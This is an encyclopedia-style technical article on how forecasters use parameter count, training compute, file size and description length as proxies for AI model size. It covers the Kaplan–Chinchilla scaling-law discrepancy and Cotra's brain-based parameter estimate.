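# Proxies for model size in compute and capability forecasting

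## What model size means and why forecasts need a stand-in for it

In machine learning, model size usually means the number of adjustable values inside an AI system. Forecasters of AI progress use that number, and several related ones, to estimate what a system cost to train, compare systems, and predict how well later systems will perform. They want to know how much a system can hold or do, but they can't measure that directly, so they rely on a size proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the system's capacity. People in the field have long argued about which proxy to trust and how far, and the choice matters for forecasts that reach years ahead.

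### Networks, parameters and tokens

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of nodes and the connections between them (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, 2024). Each connection has a strength, a number that multiplies any signal passing along it. Training adjusts these strengths, along with some values that set how sensitive the nodes are. Every number that training adjusts is a parameter. OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

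A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or single characters (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*). Most current models use parts of words, so a text has more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training text of 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

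A forward pass runs the input through the network, from the first layer of nodes to the last, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to make the correct token more probable.

The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed in operations per second. People often confuse the two.

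### Two formulas for computation

In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition during a forward pass. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has two things to compute: how the error depends on the parameters, and how it depends on the intermediate signals. By the reckoning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass. That makes 6N FLOP per token in training, and for D tokens:

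- FLOP per token to run ≈ 2N
- training compute in FLOP ≈ 6ND

Researchers still use these rules. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies 6ND to a set of dense models, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) builds a more detailed count from the same factors of two and six.

Take Chinchilla, a language model from the laboratory DeepMind, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Running it takes about 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion FLOP per token. Training it took about

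6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

To turn that into a cost, a forecaster needs the speed of the hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilisation target of over 40%. At exactly 40%, a thousand such chips would complete the training run in about 17 days, and the price of renting them for that time gives the cost. The file size is easier to calculate. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. That covers only the parameters; training needs about four times as much memory, according to the guide.

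The 2N approximation mainly leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each token with the earlier ones, which needs more compute as the text gets longer. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d) to the compute for the forward pass, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the width of the network. Chinchilla is 8,192 wide, so 2,000 tokens of context add about 2%, while around 98,000 tokens would add another 2N. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a similar correction for large vocabularies. Both corrections shrink relative to 2N as models grow.

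Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule by counting operations one kind at a time in six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule fits less well for Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while fuller counts in the same paper give 5.76 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, lets the factor of six vary from 5 to 8 depending on the type of language model. An error of 20% matters little to a forecaster comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten or a thousand.

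### What forecasters do with the number

The research organisation Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities, and regulators have acted on a similar idea. The EU's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's total. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. A forecast like this needs a single number per model, because forecasters could hardly examine what each future model will be able to do.

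The number is often missing. Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 models that it classes as notable, and Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of them have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models. Even the highest entry, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is an estimate. When a developer keeps a model's size secret, forecasters have to infer it from something they can observe from outside. They also need a proxy for the size of a brain, which has no parameter count.

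### The candidate proxies

Parameter count is the most common choice, and McKernon and colleagues call it a useful proxy for a model's overall capability. But they note that some networks have many parameters and use only a small fraction of them at a time. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token through only some of their parts. Smaller dense models can outperform such networks, so the proposed registers would record both total and active parameters.

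FLOP per token measures how much computation a model does for each token it processes. In a mixture-of-experts model, this scales with the number of active parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* uses that number in the training formula.

A model's file size is its parameter count multiplied by the number of bits used to store each parameter. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a worked example in which the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, takes up 0.248 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The same parameters would take up twice that at the 32 bits used in the original release.

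Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object in a given code. A file that stores a network is one description of it, usually longer than necessary.

Researchers measure how much a network stores by training it on data whose information content they know, then working out how many bits of it the network has retained. They divide that number by the parameter count to get bits per parameter.

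For a dense model stored at 16 bits per parameter, the first three measures are all multiples of the parameter count N: N parameters, 2N FLOP per token and 16N bits. Description length and measured storage are worth the effort to obtain because they aren't always proportional to N.

### The shortest description, and why nobody can find it

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A file of a million zeros is long but has low complexity, because a short program can print it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* covers the invariance theorem, which states that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the length of the data. For a file of many gigabytes, this constant is normally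 negligible.

Running every program shorter than the file is not a reliable way to find the shortest one that prints it, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) reproduces a proof that no other method would work either. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A few extra lines could make it search through all strings and print the first one whose complexity is at least a billion bits. Writing the number one billion takes only 30 bits, so the extended program is barely longer than the original. If the extended program is shorter than a billion bits, it contradicts the claim that no program that short can print the string. Otherwise, a larger target number leads to the same contradiction.

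A file's complexity can be approximated from above, because the length of any program that reproduces the file is an upper bound on it. More searching can lower the bound, and with unlimited time it would reach the true value, but Vitányi shows that there is no general way to tell when it has done so. The length of a compressed file plus the length of its decompressor is one such bound.

A first bound can be loose for real networks. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, studied the common 16-bit format, which uses eight bits of each parameter for an exponent that sets its scale. In the models they examined, those eight bits carried only about 2.6 bits of information, since most of the 256 possible exponents never occurred. By giving frequent exponents shorter codes, they shrank a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 141 GB to 96 GB, or about 11 bits per parameter,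 without changing any output. A saving this large could not plausibly be chance, because a counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

So 141 GB overstates what the network contains, and 96 GB may too. An untrained network is a clearer example. Developers typically fill it with the output of a pseudo-random number generator before training. A standard compressor would compress those values little better than trained ones, yet a few lines of code and the generator's starting number can reproduce the whole file.

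### Storage capacity and capability

That untrained network also has the same parameter count, FLOP per token and file size as the trained one, but it can't do anything useful. A system's storage capacity, which is how many bits of information it can retain, is different from its capability, which is how well it performs tasks. For example, a blank 140 GB disk has a large storage capacity but can't perform any tasks.

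Four dense models from the start of the decade show how poorly size can predict capability. The parameters, tokens and scores below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the compute and file sizes are calculated with the formulas above. HellaSwag tests common sense, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | File at 16 bits | HellaSwag | MMLU |
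|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 350 GB | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 560 GB | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1,060 GB | 80.2% | not given |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 GB | 80.8% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla has the smallest file and performs best. Gopher is the closest comparison, because DeepMind trained both models with nearly the same compute but gave Chinchilla fewer parameters and more text. Chinchilla also recalled more facts. On the TriviaQA quiz, given five examples and no reference material, it answered 73.2% of questions correctly, against 63.6% for Gopher. The most likely explanation is that Gopher had unused capacity. A parameter count may limit what a network can retain, but how much of that capacity it uses depends on the training.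 The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser and a few other details, and because Chinchilla read four times as much text, which gave it more chances to see test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU than on raw text prediction.

Later training widens the gap. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study with McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He explains that pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, measures how well the model compresses text but doesn't capture what reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures from his post. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal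 loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on the index (137 against 149). Loss doesn't measure storage capacity either, but these cases show that how well a network works can't simply be inferred from how well it has absorbed text.

### Four comparisons that can test a proxy

The easiest test for a proxy compares models within one family, where the design, data and training method are the same and only the size changes. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and word positions, and found that loss fell smoothly as the count rose. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence for parameter count, but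 in a dense family, FLOP per token and file size rise in step with it. The result therefore supports all three equally, and a forecaster cannot use it to choose among them for a different kind of system.

Models with different architectures can perform equally well with very different parameter counts. Merity and colleagues collected results on a standard sample of Wikipedia, scored in bits per character, where lower is better. One design reached 1.31 with 23 million parameters, and another needed 64 million for the same score. There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives how error depends on a network's effective degrees of freedom, but leaves open how to convert those into parameters, since the conversion may depend on the architecture.

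A proxy for model size can rank one year's models well and still mislead about the next year's if developers are learning to get more out of each parameter. Chinchilla, released in 2022, has 40% as many parameters as GPT-3, released in 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU. A forecaster who used parameter count to predict capability in 2020 would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The hardest size comparison is between brains and neural networks, and any forecast of human-level AI from size depends on it. A brain has no model file or record of its training data, so forecasters must first decide what in it corresponds to a parameter or a FLOP. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude depending on that decision. People also spend their lives on tasks that no network was trained for, so even when the sizes match well, forecasters still have to decide what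 performance to compare.

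## How the choice of parameters to count changed the scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute. Researchers fit it to many training runs, and developers use it to plan larger ones. For a budget of C FLOP, they need to choose how many parameters N the model should have and how many tokens D to train it on. Because C is about 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens at a fixed budget. Two groups worked out the best split for transformers, and their answers differed more at larger budgets. Much of the disagreement came from which parameters they counted.

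### Two answers for one budget

Both groups described the best model size as a power law, N ∝ Cᵃ, so that the exponent a fixes how fast the model should grow. Kaplan and colleagues put a at 0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it near 0.5 in 2022. For 1,000 times more compute, the two laws imply:

| Law | Exponent for parameters | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
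| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |

The gap is large at the scale of real models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) gives Kaplan's law with its constants filled in. Under that version, the optimal model at Chinchilla's training compute has about 800 billion parameters and is trained on 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla has less than a tenth as many parameters and was trained on more than ten times as many tokens. According to Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

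### The loss formula

Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, and the low points in between gave 0.49. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

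L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The best size for a compute budget C can be found by replacing D with C/(6N). As N rises, the size term falls and the data term rises, and the loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. That point is at N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

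This formula gave 0.46, somewhat below the other two estimates, and the reason turned out to be a mistake in the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The original confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants are:

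L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

They give an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, starts from the same formula to estimate how fast training methods improve.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law directly. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion or less, and they trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. The re-fitted formula shows where each model loses ground:

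| Model | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03, and its shorter training raises it by nearly 0.06. These figures are calculated from the formula, which Besiroglu's group fitted to much smaller models. Although the predicted losses differ by only 0.026, Chinchilla did much better on benchmarks. It led by 7.6 percentage points on MMLU, where it did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in only four. It also averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, against 54.4% for Gopher, and scored 82.3% against 71.6% on RACE-h, a reading comprehension test.

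That comparison settled which advice was better at this scale, though it relied on only two large runs, as Hoffmann and colleagues admit. It did not explain why Kaplan's group got a different exponent from the same architecture. Hoffmann's group blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model instead of matching the schedule to the number of tokens. Two papers in 2024 tested that explanation and found that it accounted for little of the difference.

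### Embedding parameters

A language model first turns each token into numbers by looking it up in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row holds d numbers, where d is the width of the network. The numbers in this table are the embedding parameters. If the model also learns a similar row for each position in the text, those numbers are embedding parameters too. The final layer, called the head, turns d numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It needs as many parameters as the token table, and some models use the same parameters for both.

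For a vocabulary of v tokens, the table has v × d parameters. The layers in between have about 12 × l × d², where l is the number of layers. Designers usually add layers roughly in proportion to width, so these middle layers grow as d³ while the table grows only as d. In a small model the vocabulary takes up most of the parameters, and in a large one it hardly registers. Porian and colleagues list both counts for the models they trained, with a vocabulary of about 50,000:

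| Layers | Width | Parameters with the head | Without the head | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 5.2 million | 0.3 million | 93.5% |
| 10 | 384 | 37 million | 18 million | 52% |
| 21 | 832 | 221 million | 179 million | 19% |
| 30 | 1,504 | 902 million | 826 million | 8.4% |

Chinchilla is 8,192 wide and has a vocabulary of about 32,000, so its table has 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

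Kaplan's group left vocabulary parameters out of the count because including them made loss seem to depend on the number of layers as well as on the parameter count. Without them, models of different depths fell on a single curve. But many of the group's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, the range in which the two counts differ most.

A simple calculation shows how leaving out the head raises the exponent. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, and two models with 5.2 million and 22.5 million parameters are each the best size for their compute budget. The larger model has 4.35 times as many parameters, so it should be trained on 4.35 times as many tokens. Without the head, the parameter counts are 0.33 million and 7.96 million, a 24-fold increase. Training compute calculated from those counts rises about 105-fold (24 × 4.35). A 24-fold rise in size for a 105-fold rise in compute gives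 an exponent of 0.68. The same calculation for models with 455 million and 902 million parameters gives 0.52.

The error causes a problem because it is not proportional to model size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data and refitted the formula. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute. They also found that Hoffmann's published model sizes do not match the published designs, with gaps of up to 15.2%. All three ways of reading the sizes still gave about 20 tokens per parameter, because those gaps were roughly proportional to model size.

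### Two accounts of the gap

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked mostly from published numbers. They took Hoffmann's loss formula, which uses total parameters, and rewrote it in terms of parameters outside the embeddings. From Hoffmann's list of models they estimated that

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N leaves out the embeddings. The cube root follows from the d³ and d growth above. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million. Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and looked for the best size at each budget. The exponent came out at 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants and 0.78 with the re-fitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. As a check, they trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters. Counting everything gave 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings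 gave 0.74.

Later experiments with small models showed the same shift. For two-layer transformers, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.742 when embedding parameters are excluded, and nearly equal growth of parameters and tokens when they are included. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose nodes communicate in pulses, reports its exponent under three ways of counting parameters and treats the total count as the main one.

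Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's setup in more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, then corrected its flaws one at a time.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Head included in the count | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
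| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's group used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, that was at least as long as the compute-optimal training run, so they needed extra tokens to finish warmup. This inflated the optimal number of tokens at small compute budgets, which made that number seem to grow more slowly with compute and the optimal number of parameters seem to grow faster. The optimizer settings had a similar bias against small models, because each step processed about half a million tokens and a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred steps.

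Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, which Hoffmann's group had thought essential, changed the exponent by only 0.03. In Pearce and Song's experiments, it raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49. The two papers agree that this effect was small, and both rank the choice of which parameters to count as the largest single cause of the discrepancy between the scaling laws.

Pearce and Song and Porian's group disagree about how much the choice of parameter count explains. In Porian's sequence, including the head accounts for 48% of the total drop in the exponent on OpenWebText2 and 38% on RefinedWeb, though making the corrections in a different order might change these shares. Part of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Kaplan's raw data gave an exponent of 0.88, which his group lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens per step.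 Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, whereas Porian's group began from 0.88. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Porian's group also reproduced the adjusted figure, getting 0.72 by keeping the tuned settings and restoring both the old count and the long warmup. If the count alone raises the exponent from 0.50 to 0.74, none of the increase is left to attribute to the warmup.

Porian's breakdown is probably closer to what happened in Kaplan's study, since it comes from real training runs at about Kaplan's scale. Pearce and Song rely on a simulation and on experiments with about a thousandth of the compute. They regard their paper and Porian's as complementary.

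Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, go further in Porian's direction. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using six ways of counting them, and found that the choice of count made little difference but tuning mattered. With four combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Lourie's group tested whether each count gives a usable law for the loss. Two counts can both pass that test and still recommend different model sizes for a larger budget, so the result contradicts Pearce and Song less than it seems to.

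Researchers still don't agree on which parameters to count. Pearce and Song recommend counting all of them, partly because embeddings store meaningful facts about language. Porian's group counts the head but not the input table, since looking up a row takes almost no computation. The disagreement persists because the formulas use N in two ways. In 6ND it represents the compute needed to process a token, and in A/N^α it represents how much the model can learn. The input table adds to the second but hardly to the first, so no single count is exact for both. Mixture-of-experts models also require a choice between total and active parameters, as *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) points out.

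### The ratio of tokens to parameters since then

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and newer work has found similar ratios but hasn't settled on a figure. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, with no trend as compute grows. Because the amount of text in a token can vary, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures bytes per parameter instead.

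Whether the ratio stays constant is less clear. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a scaling law called Farseer, which predicts that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) analyses data from the Farseer study and finds that the best size grows as the square root of compute, which means a constant ratio. The form of the loss formula is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one on the Farseer data. On the full set, Hoffmann's explains 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%, but on an L-shaped subset the figures are 95.4% and 99.5%. Hoffmann's own data also leave some doubt about whether the ratio is constant. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that the method of fixed budgets is biased, and its re-fit of 217 of the smaller runs gives an exponent of 0.56 to 0.57.

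Experimental design is one cause of the confusion. If a study trains every model at about the same ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N), the two rise together and the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that Kaplan's formula, when fitted to such runs, predicted runs at other ratios poorly. It explained 50% of the variation on average, compared with 78% for Hoffmann's formula.

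Developers often ignore the optimum. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the optimum gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. This optimum does not account for the cost of running the model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on far more text than the rule suggests. A forecaster who assumes 20 tokens per parameter when estimating model size from training compute will therefore tend to overestimate the size of these models.

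### What a parameter count predicts within one architecture

For dense transformers with billions of parameters, the choice of which parameters to count barely affects the stated size, and the formula's size term describes the effect of parameters on loss well. Extrapolating an exponent fitted to small models is dangerous, however, because an error of a few million parameters at the bottom of the range can become a fivefold error in the recommended size after a 1,000-fold increase in compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, found the same pattern when it fitted one set of models with and without embeddings in the parameter count, as the two laws diverged further with increasing scale.

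Even a correct parameter count predicts loss only when combined with the number of training tokens. By the re-fitted formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would match the loss of Gopher, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

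## Deriving a model's size from the human brain

A scaling law can estimate the compute needed to train a large network, but the forecaster first has to choose the network's size. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) derives that size from the human brain. Ajeya Cotra wrote this draft report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. A brain has no parameter count, so she estimated how much computation it does and converted that into parameters. Her estimate was about 300 trillion parameters (3 × 10¹⁴), some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

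### Counting the brain's computation

The estimate of the brain's computation came from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count based on synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The count multiplies three numbers:

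brain FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith put the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses every second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. He allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse for complications, such as the way a spike's effect changes over the following milliseconds. This gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

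Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith bases his lower rate mainly on the brain's energy supply. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but they may miss many neurons that rarely fire.

Determining when neurons fire also takes computation. In Open Philanthropy's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for each of about 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would plausibly fit in the same range, but was less sure of that.

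Other methods give very different answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming its job is to detect edges and motion. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

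Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. The count gives a sufficient number, but a better design might need far fewer.

### From computation to parameters

Cotra started from computation because it seemed more "fundamental" to her than parameter count. FLOP can be compared across network designs, and even between a neural network and an ordinary program.

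She raised the central estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*. An informal comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano also supported the increase, since human technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

Her unit was FLOP per subjective second. Epoch AI defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model that reads 4,000 words per second gets through about 1,000 subjective seconds every second. With this unit, a model doesn't count as larger just because it runs on faster hardware.

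To convert computation into parameters, Cotra needed to know how much computation a network does with each parameter. She used two ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per parameter per forward pass | 1 to 100 | Existing networks |
| Forward passes per subjective second | 0.1 to 10 | Human speeds and synapse firing rates |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | 0.1 to 1,000 | Product of the two |
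| Parameters at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second | 10¹⁷ to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ divided by the product |

The range for forward passes per second came from three sources. Synapses carry a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes per second.

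The middle of the combined range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which would give 10¹⁵ parameters. Cotra chose about 30 instead. Models with fewer parameters need less training data, so she expected developers to try to get more computation out of each parameter. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives her central figure of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The 2N rule for dense models gives a similar answer. At four words (about 5.6 tokens) per second, a dense model does about 11 FLOP per parameter per second, so 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would correspond to 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

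Cotra noted that her figure is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, but the two numbers aren't independent. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate and a number of FLOP per spike. Cotra then divided by a number of passes per second, which she based partly on firing rates, and by a number of FLOP per parameter. If the two rates are equal, and FLOP per spike equals FLOP per parameter, they cancel out and leave the synapse count times her tenfold allowance for inefficiency. The calculation therefore assumes much of the analogy between synapses and parameters that it seems to support.

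The ratio of FLOP to parameters also describes only the common designs of 2020, and Cotra gave two exceptions. The chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters, so her ratio would predict too many parameters for it. Google's GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass, so the ratio would predict too few.

### How size enters the training estimate

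The forecast needed the cost of training such a model, which Cotra estimated with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model does per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting text, H might be about one token. For a skill whose results show only after years, it could be years. K × P^α is the number of stretches of experience of length H that the model needs, and K and α come from existing scaling results. In one of her examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.

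Cotra called her main estimates the neural network anchors, and they come in three versions that differ only in H. The short version has a middle value of about 32 subjective seconds, the medium one nearly nine hours and the long one about a year. With H at 32 seconds and her central values for F and P, the calculation is:

- stretches of experience = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴
- training FLOP = 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10³²

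Cotra used a range for each input, so her medians differ somewhat from this single-value calculation. They were about 10³¹ FLOP for the short version, 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium and 10³⁸ for the long. She gave the three versions 20%, 30% and 15% of the weight in her forecast. The rest went to other approaches, including one based on the size of the genome, and to the possibility that every approach's estimate was too low.

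The next table shows what a tenfold error in size does to the estimate:

| Change | F | P | Training FLOP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10³² | |
| Ten times the parameters | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 6.3 times |
| Ten times the FLOP | 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10³³ | 10 times |
| Both | 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 63 times |

The last row applies because Cotra calculated P from F, so an error in the brain's FLOP/s affects both the compute needed to run the model and the amount of data it needs. If data should grow in proportion to parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues found two years later, α is 1 and a tenfold increase in F multiplies training compute by 100. With α at 0.8, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s makes the training estimate vary by a factor of 16 million. H has an even larger effect, because Cotra let it vary by a factor of a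 billion. She called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

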